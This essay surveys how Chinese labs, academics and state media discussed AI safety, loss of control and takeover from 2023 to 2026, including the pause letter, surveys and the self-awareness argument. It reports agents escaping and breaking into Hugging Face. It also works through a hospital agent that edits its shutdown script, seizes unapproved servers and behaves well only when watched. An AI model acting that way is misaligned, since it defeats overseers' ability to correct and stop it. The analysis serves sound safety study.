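# How Chinese AI laboratories and academics have discussed AI safety and AI takeover since 2023

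## Who speaks about AI risk in China, and what their words mean

Since 2023, Chinese companies, scientists, officials and commentators have publicly debated whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, and what to do if it could. China and the United States are the two main centres of work on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The debate therefore matters to people outside China, though few of them follow it. In June 2025, Thomas Mahnken of the American defence think tank CSBA told a congressional hearing he suspected that China had no parallel conversation about the risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 newsletter essay by Logogram, cites his remark as an example of what people who don't read Chinese tend to assume. In December 2026, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in Bloomberg,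 in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry was finding it increasingly hard to treat safety as a minor issue.

### Four terms

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*, in most Chinese documents) means that AI systems act outside human oversight in a way people cannot readily correct. An agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, would be out of control if it left its test environment and copied itself to new servers faster than engineers could delete the copies. In July 2026, agents from the American developer OpenAI did part of this when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (NDTV, *Explained*).

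AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive power over the future. China's official AI safety framework of September 2024 outlines one way this could happen. According to NDTV, the framework does not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, replicates itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If terrorists used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed everyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an AI takeover.

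Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend. A misaligned system told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of trying to make them happy, as its developers intended.

A company can lose control of an AI agent for a weekend without an AI takeover, and a takeover could happen without killing anyone. Some disagreements in China are between people who accept one of these dangers but doubt another.

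### One word for safety and security

English speakers distinguish safety, which is protection from accidents, from security, which is protection from enemies. Chinese speakers use *anquan* (安全) for both. A translator has to pick one or write "safety/security," as Jeffrey Ding does in his newsletter ChinAI. The title of the 2024 framework has been translated both ways. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that released it, calls it the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in English. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark 2024), which introduced the document to a law firm's clients, uses "security" instead.

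For years party leaders have said that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) examined the context in which leaders used the phrase and concluded that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over its AI more than the technical safety of the systems. On that reading, the danger is something like an American embargo rather than an AI system that disobeys people. The English translation, "safe, reliable and controllable", can be mistaken for a promise to keep AI under human control.

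But *anquan* can also refer to public safety. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that the neighbouring clauses deal with disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, while AI-generated content appears in a separate passage. He judged that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, though he could not tell which ones.

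In other documents the political sense comes first. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), published by China Media Project, examines a standard that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, released in March 2025 in the name of AI *anquan*. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are first on the list. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC), also describes political requirements in the technical standards for generative AI. Colville argues that Sheehan and others see too much convergence between Chinese and Western ideas of safety. But the two men base their arguments on different documents, and *anquan* may not mean the same thing in both.

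### The speakers and what they answer to

Private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now also Z.AI) build the Chinese models best known abroad. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in the Chinese market. The companies answer to their owners and customers, and also to the CAC, since they must file a model with it before they can legally launch the model. Their executives take less part in public debate than American executives do. Sheehan thinks they are less eager and less able to shape it, and he notes that the government draws its advisory bodies mostly from academia.

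Two laboratories stand between industry and the universities. Both have state backing, which gives them a reason to stay close to official priorities. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit founded in 2018, was among the first organisations in China to develop large language models. Its chairman is Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University. Shanghai AI Laboratory is led by Zhou Bowen, formerly of IBM and the online retailer JD.com. It is one of the country's most active centres of safety research, and Logogram credits it with much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

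Universities also work within political limits. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that their presidents are generally party officials. Within those limits, a senior professor can carry great weight. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing holds a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Gao Wen of Peking University is, by Sheehan's account, the only scientist who has led the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, in a study session on AI. Zhang Bo, also of Tsinghua, helped to found the field in China. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the subject.

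Some scholars work closer to government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the expert committee that called in 2021 for AI to always remain under human control. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee for AI governance and has briefed the United Nations Security Council. Singer and colleagues trace the China AI Safety and Development Association to this circle. The association debuted in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members represent China in talks abroad, but in mid-2025 Singer and colleagues saw few signs that the association itself would test models at home.

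The regulators answer to the party leadership. They include the CAC and the ministries of industry, science and public security. The industry ministry has a think tank, CAICT, that publishes at length on AI risk. People move easily between these institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the members of a standards group that began work in March 2026. Zhou Bowen chairs it, and his deputies come from CAICT, two state cybersecurity bodies and a research institute of the public security ministry. When Zhou gives a talk, he may be speaking as a scientist, as the head of a laboratory or as someone who helps write the rules.

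State media carry the official view but also publish other views, so a single article in a state newspaper is poor evidence of a party line. In September 2026, after the heads of three American companies had called for a slower pace of AI development, China Daily's editorial writers described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Seven months earlier, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) had warned that even small gaps between human values and the goals of a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, could lead to catastrophe.

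English readers learn much of what they know about these people through Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety and governance from Beijing and, more recently, Singapore. Brian Tse, a former J.P. Morgan banker, founded the group and runs it. His conference biography, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), also lists him as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The group calls itself a social enterprise, and the host of Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduced it as independent. Concordia AI publishes a recurring survey with the same title, a newsletter called *AI Safety in China*, and the results of its own risk tests on frontier models. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

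Concordia also takes part in what it reports on. It wrote a risk-management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it works under the same political limits as everyone else in Beijing. Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks, which is also the premise of the cooperation his group promotes. This is no reason to distrust Concordia's reporting, which is often the only reporting available. But two English accounts of Chinese opinion may agree because both rely on Concordia, so it is worth checking their sources.

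### Before 2023

By 2015, Huang Tiejun was already writing about a "superbrain" that might match or surpass the human brain. He was hopeful about it but allowed that people might meet either angels or devils. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang published a long essay on the risks of superintelligence. Ding translated it in *ChinAI Newsletter #14* and asked in the headline whether Zhao was "the Bostrom of China". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did the most to make AI takeover a subject of academic argument.

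Computer scientists disagreed about whether to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University argued in the China Computer Federation's magazine that mainstream researchers did not aim for AGI and should not. Huang replied in the next issue that humanity could not remain satisfied with a weak version of AI.

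Three years later, Huang and Gao Wen were the last two of seven authors on *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), one of the first substantial Chinese treatments of the danger that machines could escape human control. "Security" in the title is again *anquan*. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through an advisory project on AI *anquan* and "independent and controllable" development, where "controllable" means not depending on foreigners rather than keeping machines under human control.

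Liu and colleagues draw heavily on Bostrom. They argue that an AGI that can redesign itself will improve faster with each round, until it is far beyond its makers' understanding. Its makers cannot look inside it to see its goals. They also cannot rely on its past behaviour, because a system may obey while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Tests early in development are therefore weak evidence of later reliability. Liu and colleagues conclude that if intelligence explodes in this way, the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic", and people must prepare beforehand to avoid it.

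Their remedies include better theory, technical standards and outside monitoring that can interrupt a system in the middle of an action. For the choice of an AGI's motives they take over Bostrom's list of four methods:

- writing the rules or goals in directly;
- limiting the system's ambitions;
- starting from a system whose motives are acceptable and making it more intelligent;
- giving the system a procedure for working out the right norms for itself.

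They see problems with several of these, and use the system told to make people smile to illustrate how hard it is to specify a goal. They also complain that Chinese universities and companies focus more on developing AI than on the *anquan* of AGI.

Sheehan finds nothing especially new in the argument but thinks the paper is notable because of Gao's standing. Logogram is more critical, with good reason. Liu and colleagues want AGI to develop humanlike consciousness in one passage, apparently meaning the human ability to learn from few examples, but in another they treat consciousness as what makes a machine dangerous. The paper does show that by 2021 Bostrom's argument had reached scientists with access to the party's top leaders. It is less clear how far it had convinced them, since Gao described AGI as a distant possibility at a Shanghai conference in July 2024.

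By March 2023 the subject was respectable enough for a survey. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023) drew 1,032 valid questionnaires, and the organisers invited 63 experts through BAAI and the main professional societies. Within weeks the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

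### What a public statement shows

According to Logogram, experts in China generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and prominent people occasionally repeat a message on instruction. Experts have considerable room to speak where the leadership has not yet settled on a position. If this account is right, how much weight a statement deserves depends on the official position at the time.

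Chinese officials have used versions of the demand that AI remain under human control since 2021, and Xi Jinping made it himself in Shanghai in July 2026, NDTV reports. A scientist who repeats it risks nothing and reveals little about his own views. Asking companies to stop training their largest models is riskier and more revealing, since China's leaders worry at least as much about falling further behind the United States as about safety. Scorn for American warnings now reveals less than it did. A Chinese engineer who dismissed talk of extinction in 2023 was probably giving his own opinion, but one who does so today may be following the foreign ministry, whose spokesman condemned "fearmongering" in September 2026.

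Silence is harder to read, because a researcher who never mentions takeover may think it impossible or may think it imprudent to discuss.

Logogram points out that most of the statements in the essay come from Chinese-language sources, and that many are speeches to Chinese listeners that nobody promoted abroad. This is a good reply to foreigners who suspect that the warnings are staged to deceive them. But Logogram allows that some experts may be motivated by vanity and mainly want to be counted among the world's far-sighted technologists. This is most plausible for those who came to the subject late and have said little of substance.

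### Four positions

The Chinese debate turns on four positions:

- A machine without a self cannot take over, because it has no will of its own.
- Advanced AI may escape human control, and people need to act on this urgently.
- The risk is real, but governments and developers can manage it while development goes on.
- The alarm is exaggerated, or serves American interests.

One person may hold more than one of these views. Zhang Bo has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Yet in 2022 he told an audience in Wuzhen that people had already lost control of neural networks, when machine intelligence was still rudimentary.

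## The 2023 pause letter and the Chinese response

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should include every key developer and that outsiders should be able to verify it. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

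Laboratories and independent experts would use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the work. Other AI research could continue. The letter also contains demands that do not depend on a pause, including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

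The request was addressed to "all AI labs", but few of them could have acted on it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it was meant for "a very small pool of actors" able to train models more powerful than GPT-4. Chinese companies were probably not among them. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, estimated that week that they were about two years behind GPT-4. If he was right, a Chinese developer could have complied with the letter without changing its work, and people in China were mostly debating a pause that would have affected American companies.

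### The Chinese who signed

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the letter. It leaked early on social media, and the Future of Life Institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names, but the institute vouched for the names at the top of the list. Zeng is among them in its copy of 5 May 2023, which gives a total of 27,565 signatures. That month he also explained his decision in an interview with Shen (沈, 2023) for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi").

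Zeng told Shen that AI companies were all rushing into large models, but few explained how they would guard against the risks. He said generative models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. In his view, the models' fabrications were already damaging trust, and people were handing decisions to tools that could not bear responsibility for them. He thought a six-month pause was worth trying but too short to think the risks through and prevent them. He also said AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

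Yet Zeng called the models information-processing tools that only look intelligent, with no real understanding and no concept of "I". The two views are compatible, since a tool without understanding can do a lot of damage when people trust it as if it understood.

In an article on the same page, Shen told readers that the signatories feared AI would take away the meaning of human life and break up human relationships, not that it would overtake human intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's question about whether to build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which Shen paraphrases a few lines earlier. Readers who knew the letter only from Wenhui Bao would have thought it less alarming than it was.

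Five other signatories explained their reasons in April in the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's AI research institute, was the most alarmed. He said some people had thought AI would need decades or centuries to outgrow human beings, but "we only have a couple of years". He also said people could not count on a stronger AI to keep any compassion for them, since ChatGPT had learned from human writing and might inherit the bad in human nature along with the good. His plan, which had little to do with safety protocols, was for people to use the remaining time to evolve alongside AI "in the metaverse" and coach it to be good.

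The other four had more ordinary worries, according to the South China Morning Post:

- Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology hoped that big companies would coordinate their work on large language models. He expected many people to lose their jobs, and he did not agree with everything in the letter.
- Zhao Yaxiong, a former Amazon employee who runs a software start-up, saw a dangerous sign in the use of ChatGPT to grade research papers, because it meant that AI had begun to judge human work.
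- Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, talked mainly about homework. His university was asking students to avoid ChatGPT for a semester while it worked out a policy.
- Chen Yongli, who founded a start-up for internet-connected devices, said that people should not take ChatGPT's power lightly.

Of these six signatories, only Cai said he signed mainly because he feared that AI might turn against people. None of the six ran a company that trained frontier models, and the institute's list of prominent signatories includes no executive of a Chinese AI developer.

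Signing does not seem to have been politically dangerous. On 3 April, the China Daily opinion column *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) called for pressing the "suspension button" on giant AI systems as the only way to keep them from becoming uncontrollable. The same newspaper had just reported that leading Chinese companies did not want a pause. The leadership had apparently not settled on a view of the letter, so statements from that spring are better evidence of people's own views than many later ones. Zeng's position had not changed two months later, when he and two Tsinghua researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023).

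### A survey of 566 people

Two centres that Zeng leads, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (CAIEG) and the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), put an anonymous questionnaire online to find out what others in China thought. By 4 April 2023, 566 people from most of China's provinces had filled it in. The centres' *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* reports the results as percentages. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from those percentages.

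| View of a six-month pause | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it for systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Supports it for all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Does not support it | 30.57% | 173 |
| Does not believe it would work | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for | 6.88% | 39 |

Supporters of either kind of pause make up 33.04% of respondents and outnumber opponents by 14. CLAI and CAIEG do not account for the other 39 people, who may have been undecided or skipped the question. Their answers could have reversed the order. Even in a properly random sample of this size, a gap of two and a half percentage points would be too small to show which side was larger. The 167 people who thought a pause would not work are also hard to classify, because someone can favor a proposal and still doubt that it would work.

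Respondents were much less divided on regulation, with 90.81% saying that an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Among those who opposed the pause, 82.66% agreed. Most respondents also expected large models to have a positive effect on society (86.04%) and on themselves (84.1%).

CLAI and CAIEG do not describe how they found their respondents. An open online questionnaire attracts people who already care about the subject, and 92.05% of the respondents had heard of giant AI models before taking part. People who follow a centre for long-term AI are also more likely than most to want a pause. Zeng, the first author of the results, had signed the letter. All this could have inflated support for a pause, but two thirds of the respondents did not back one of either kind, and Zeng published the result even though it did not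 endorse the letter.

His team carelessly reported 45.71% both as the share of the pause's opponents who work on large models and as the share of large-model workers who oppose the pause. The first can't be right, because there were 173 opponents, and 79 of them would be 45.66% while 80 would be 46.24%. The second works if 70 respondents were large-model workers, since 32 out of 70 is 45.71%. A total of 70 also fits the published figure of 81.43% for large-model workers who wanted mandatory rules, which would be 57 people.

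On the first reading, nearly half of the opponents of a pause were people whose jobs depended on the models. But if there were 70 such workers, they made up 32 of the 173 opponents, or less than a fifth. They were still more likely to oppose a pause than respondents in general.

CLAI and CAIEG also attribute an opinion about competition between nations to 0.15% of the participants, which is impossible because it is less than one person. Some of the comparisons between professions may rest on very few people. Psychologists and cognitive scientists were the most worried about society, with 23.52% expecting harm, but four people out of 17 would produce that figure.

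The most striking result, that 90.81% wanted mandatory rules, is probably also the least informative. The question does not specify what the rules would require, so respondents could agree without accepting any particular restriction. It also concerns models already in use, while the letter was about training new ones. The government was also moving toward mandatory rules. On 11 April, a week after the count, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI.

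A year later Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems. They paid a small reward and recruited through online forums open only to students of each university, so they knew much better who was answering. Of the students, 35.16% supported a pause, 43.29% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Support was close to Zeng's 33%. Opposition was higher, perhaps partly because there was no separate answer for people who thought a pause would fail.

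Corvino and Li compare these figures with American polls, in which 51% to 61% of adults supported a pause. The gap is large, but the American polls covered a cross-section of adults, while one Chinese survey covered elite students and the other covered mostly people familiar with large models. Only 17.32% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, so at least half of those who wanted a pause must have wanted it for some other reason, as did most of the signatories who spoke to the South China Morning Post.

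### The case against a pause

Chinese executives responded almost at once. On 30 March, at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in southern China, Du Lan of the speech-technology company iFlytek said her company did not want a pause or even a slowdown. "Once tech advances, there is no way to stop or reverse it", she said (China Daily, 2023). Shen Dou of the search company Baidu, which already had a competitor to ChatGPT, said Chinese companies should act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much. The economist Justin Yifu Lin told people to embrace the change rather than worry about it.

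Du's claim is too strong, because scientists did halt some recombinant DNA experiments over safety fears. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for continuing, a precedent that the Future of Life Institute cites. A better argument for her view is that a pause holds only if every leading laboratory joins and each can see that the others have stopped. Any laboratory that kept training in secret would gain half a year on its rivals. The letter called for a system to track computing power, which suggests that nobody could yet detect such a laboratory. Some of the survey's respondents called the proposal "just a show". An introduction to the letter in *专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023) ("Experts call for a pause in AI development"), from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), also described quick government action as unlikely.

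The institute replied that very few developers were involved, and that the amount of computation in a training run is a reasonable measure of a model's power. It also believed that the companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop alone. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody could enforce a pause, but weaker evidence that one would happen. In May, Shen reported that OpenAI was unwilling to stop or slow down despite knowing the risks. The sceptics of 2023 were right in practice, but they had not shown that a pause was impossible. In September 2026, the heads of three American companies asked for a slower pace.

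Zhou Hongyi argued that it was too early for Chinese companies to worry because they were two years behind. In a Weibo post reported by China Daily (Liu, 2023, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*), he wrote that the biggest risk to security was *not* developing such models, which would bring a new industrial revolution and make countries more competitive. *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (Global Times, 2023) adds that Zhou's company, 360, was among those that had already shown work on a model of their own. Zhou therefore had a commercial interest as well as a patriotic one.

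This supports a serious objection, which is that a pause protects whoever is ahead, whatever its proponents intend. A country that stops while it is behind stays behind and has to depend on foreign technology in the meantime. Whoever leads when the pause begins will also have the most influence over the rules that come out of it.

The letter set the limit at GPT-4, which weakens Zhou's objection. OpenAI would have had to stop, while 360, Baidu and iFlytek could have kept training until they matched GPT-4. By Zhou's estimate of the gap, six months would have closed a quarter of it. Americans also saw that a pause could let other countries catch up, and the institute replied that six months was too short for that. Zhou's objection is much stronger against a halt to all large-model research, which only 32 of the survey's respondents wanted, or against a government moratorium with no end date.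 His advice not to worry yet applies only until Chinese companies catch up.

Liang Zheng, deputy dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, thought that governments could manage AI without pausing its development. He told Shen that new technologies usually present regulators with a dilemma, because nobody can foresee the effects at first, and by the time they are visible it is late and expensive to act. People have escaped this dilemma before by adjusting as they went. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale and were still adding safety devices such as airbags a century later. Liang thought that the response to generative AI was reasonably prompt, and China did publish draft rules less than five months after ChatGPT's release. By his account, the rules required reliable training data and disclosure of AI-generated content, and imposed liability for damage.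 He wanted strict control in high-risk fields and little more than labelling for office work and entertainment.

This is the most persuasive of the Chinese objections, and it matches what most of the survey's respondents wanted. It is less persuasive for loss of control. Engineers can improve the next model of a car after bad brakes kill some people, but there might be no second chance after an AI system had escaped for good. Liang's three requirements address the false content that troubled Zeng, but none of them would help with such a system. Liang conceded that the technology was moving "too fast" this time.

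Other opponents thought the models were overrated. If so, a pause would give up benefits to prevent a danger that doesn't exist. Some respondents told CLAI and CAIEG that large models would not lead to real intelligence and that the state should not give them priority in its investment. Liang compared intelligence to a sphere: AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had covered a pinpoint of it, and large models had covered the surface but were still far from the core.

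Zeng shared this low opinion of the models but still signed the letter, as did Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), did not share other people's worries about intelligent machines arriving soon. Concluding that there is nothing to pause for because the models are not really intelligent requires assuming that only a real mind could do serious harm. Some Chinese commentators made this assumption, arguing that a machine without self-awareness could not threaten human control.

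Western critics also doubted that the letter was workable or its picture of AI realistic. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that four researchers whose work the letter cited expressed concern about it. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, whose work the letter cites, found it unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" and accused the letter's writers of ignoring harms that AI was already causing. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) also reported her complaints. A law professor told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, was a hypocrite because his company Tesla had fought hard against accountability for its self-driving cars.

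Chinese executives said little about present harms and talked mostly about productivity, competition and the danger of being left behind. In China, Zeng Yi, who supported the letter, put the most emphasis on the damage AI was already doing, and he gave it as a reason to sign.

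## The view that only a self-aware machine could take over

In early April 2023 the Chinese financial newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) published several academics' comments on the pause letter. The academics said that GPT-4 only does what people tell it to do. They considered self-awareness the crucial threshold and thought GPT-4 was nowhere near it. One of them compared human intelligence to the speed of light, as a limit that no computer could exceed.

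This account is second-hand, from a comment on an English-language internet forum that summarised the article without naming the academics. The commenter gave the academics' positions but not their arguments, so the academics may have had better reasons than the ones reconstructed here. The commenter thought that Western researchers also rely on intuition for such questions, because nobody has verified knowledge about whether AI could surpass people.

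Set out in steps, the argument from self-awareness is roughly this:

- An AI system could take over only by acting on aims of its own, against its instructions.
- Only a self-aware system can have aims of its own.
- GPT-4 is not self-aware, and neither is anything close to it.
- Therefore neither GPT-4 nor anything close to it could take over.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. But using the argument to justify continuing to train larger models also requires assuming that people would notice a machine approaching self-awareness early enough to stop.

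### What "self-awareness" can mean

The usual Chinese term is 自我意识 (*ziwo yishi*), which translators render as "self-awareness" or "self-consciousness". It can refer to at least four things:

- **Conscious experience.** Being the system feels like something, as having a toothache does.
- **A concept of oneself.** The system represents itself as one thing among others and can tell its own actions from theirs.
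- **Situational awareness.** The system has usable knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, for example that it is a language model and that someone is testing it.
- **Goals of its own.** The system pursues ends that its developers and users did not give it.

A creature or machine can have one of these without the others. A mouse probably feels pain without having much of a concept of itself. A car's navigation program tracks the car's own position, but few people think the program feels anything.

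Chinese scientists had blurred these meanings before 2023. In their 2021 paper, Liu and colleagues warned of the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram thinks "consciousness" there covers what English-speaking researchers call situational awareness and scheming (secretly working against one's developers). If so, saying that a machine becomes dangerous once it is conscious is close to saying that it becomes dangerous once it evades control, which few would dispute.

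The premises of the argument need different meanings of the word:

| Meaning | Would a takeover require it? | Did GPT-4 lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience | Nobody has shown why it would | Probably, though no accepted test exists |
| A concept of oneself | Perhaps a thin one | Disputed |
| Situational awareness | Yes, for a takeover that the system plans | Only partly |
| Goals of its own | Yes, if takeover means revolt | Probably, when used as a chatbot |

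The claim that GPT-4 lacked self-awareness is most plausible if the word means conscious experience. The argument then needs a reason why a system that feels nothing could not have aims, and the academics' reported remarks include none. If the word means having goals of one's own, then by definition only a self-aware system has them. In that case the argument amounts to the claim that GPT-4 has no goals of its own, which is about how it behaves and how its developers trained it, not whether it has an inner life.

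A planned takeover probably requires situational awareness, because a system that does not know that people can switch it off cannot plan to prevent them. But such awareness comes in degrees, and GPT-4 could already state that it was a language model made by OpenAI. Anyone who uses situational awareness as a threshold therefore has to specify how much is too much.

### The case for the threshold

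Zeng Yi's view that the models have no real understanding and no concept of "I" is a good starting point for defending the threshold, and a defender can take it further than Zeng did. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. When it writes that it wants to be free, it continues a pattern from the many stories in which machines say such things. People resist death because they have selves to protect, and they seek power partly because evolution favoured ancestors who sought it, but a program has no such history. If it has no concept of itself, it cannot prefer its own survival to anyone else's, and if it does not understand what an off switch is for, it cannot plan around the people who might use it. Any goal it seems to have belongs to its programmers, just as the people who fire a missile choose its target.

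This is a strong argument against the scenario in which a machine becomes self-aware, resents its makers and rebels. It also fitted most people's experience of AI by April 2023, when they had seen only chatbots that answered a question and then did nothing until the next one.

Some people who worried about a takeover also assumed that it would require a self-aware machine. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The arrival of posthuman civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question"), the Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu (汪, 2023) pointed out that people pride themselves on being the only conscious animal. He then asked whether an AI with humanlike consciousness, but without the body's limits on memory and stamina, would push people off the "throne" and take their place. Wang is more anxious than the academics in National Business Daily, but he too treats consciousness as what would make AI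 a rival.

According to Logogram, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would require giving it self-awareness, though he considers this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not resemble ours. Yet he has also warned that a conscious AI could cause a catastrophe. Zhang sees another conflict, between intelligence and control, that has little to do with self-awareness. To make machines more intelligent, he says, "we need to give them a certain degree of freedom and initiative", and a machine with that freedom will not obey completely.

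Zeng, who signed the pause letter, did not conclude that systems without a self are safe. He told Shen that governing AI was no longer optional.

### How a machine without a self could resist

The standard reply to the threshold argument is that a system's reasons to resist control can come from the task people gave it. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. A system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal will, for almost any goal, do better if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more computing power, money and information. It can therefore try to preserve itself and gain resources without having an instinct to do either. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched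 off because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off.

The argument needs few assumptions, as a worked example shows. A hospital tells an agent to convert its old patient records by Friday, and the agent chooses whatever gives it the best chance of finishing on time. On the servers it has, it has an 80% chance if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 10% chance that an engineer will shut the job down first. If the agent simply does the work, its chance of finishing on time is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

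Suppose the agent can edit the script that engineers use for shutdowns, which would cut the chance of an interruption to 1%. It can also take over idle servers without asking, which would raise its chance of finishing, if uninterrupted, from 80% to 95%. If it does both, its overall chance of finishing is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. An agent whose only goal is to finish will therefore edit the script and take the servers.

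The calculation involves no feelings or resentment, and the goal is the hospital's own. The agent needs only enough situational awareness to predict that a shutdown would stop the job. It does not need a self in any richer sense. This is the main weakness in the claim that GPT-4 only does what people tell it to do. Even if the claim is true, a system can do harm by following instructions if people left out something they cared about.

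The hospital could deduct points when it catches the agent editing the script. This example ignores the servers and assumes that the agent will certainly finish unless someone interrupts it. The agent gets 1 point for finishing and loses half a point if it is caught editing. Leaving the script alone then scores 0.90 on average, while editing it scores 0.99 minus half the probability of being caught. Editing still scores higher if that probability is below 18%. The penalty works on an agent that expects to be caught, but an agent that can tell when nobody is watching will behave well only when it is watched.

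Russell prefers to make the system uncertain about what people want. If an engineer then tries to switch it off, the system has evidence that it is doing something wrong, and so a reason to allow it. It is an open question whether engineers can build this uncertainty into a very capable system and preserve it as the system learns. The proposal doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious.

However, the reply describes an ideal planner, while developers train language models to imitate text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. A model may not notice that it has a reason to resist, or its training may have made it unwilling to act on one. A chatbot that only answers questions also has few chances to take control of anything. A model might have reason to disable one script to meet a Friday deadline, but taking over the world would be too slow and risky for that purpose.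 The argument applies most to systems with open-ended goals, long plans and wide access to other computers, which GPT-4 did not closely resemble in April 2023.

In a better version of the threshold argument, the threshold is a stable set of aims. A system that resists one shutdown escapes control briefly, but to take over, it would have to pursue the same aims for months, through many interruptions and in many copies. A defender could reasonably call such a set of aims a self and say that language models do not have one. But engineers can supply much of this stability without intending to create a mind, by giving an agent standing instructions and a memory. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version of the official framework, already lists long-term memory among the abilities of agents.

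People could also put AI in charge without any machine trying to take over. Wang asks whether ChatGPT empowers people or is a trap in which they dethrone themselves, a concern close to Zeng's worry about people handing decisions to AI. If governments, banks and armies came to depend on AI decisions that nobody could check or reverse, AI systems would hold decisive power without having disobeyed anyone. The argument from self-awareness does not cover this case, because its first premise holds only if a takeover has to be a revolt.

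### Intelligence and the speed of light

The claim that machines cannot surpass human intelligence is separate. If true, it would rule out superintelligence whether or not machines ever became self-aware.

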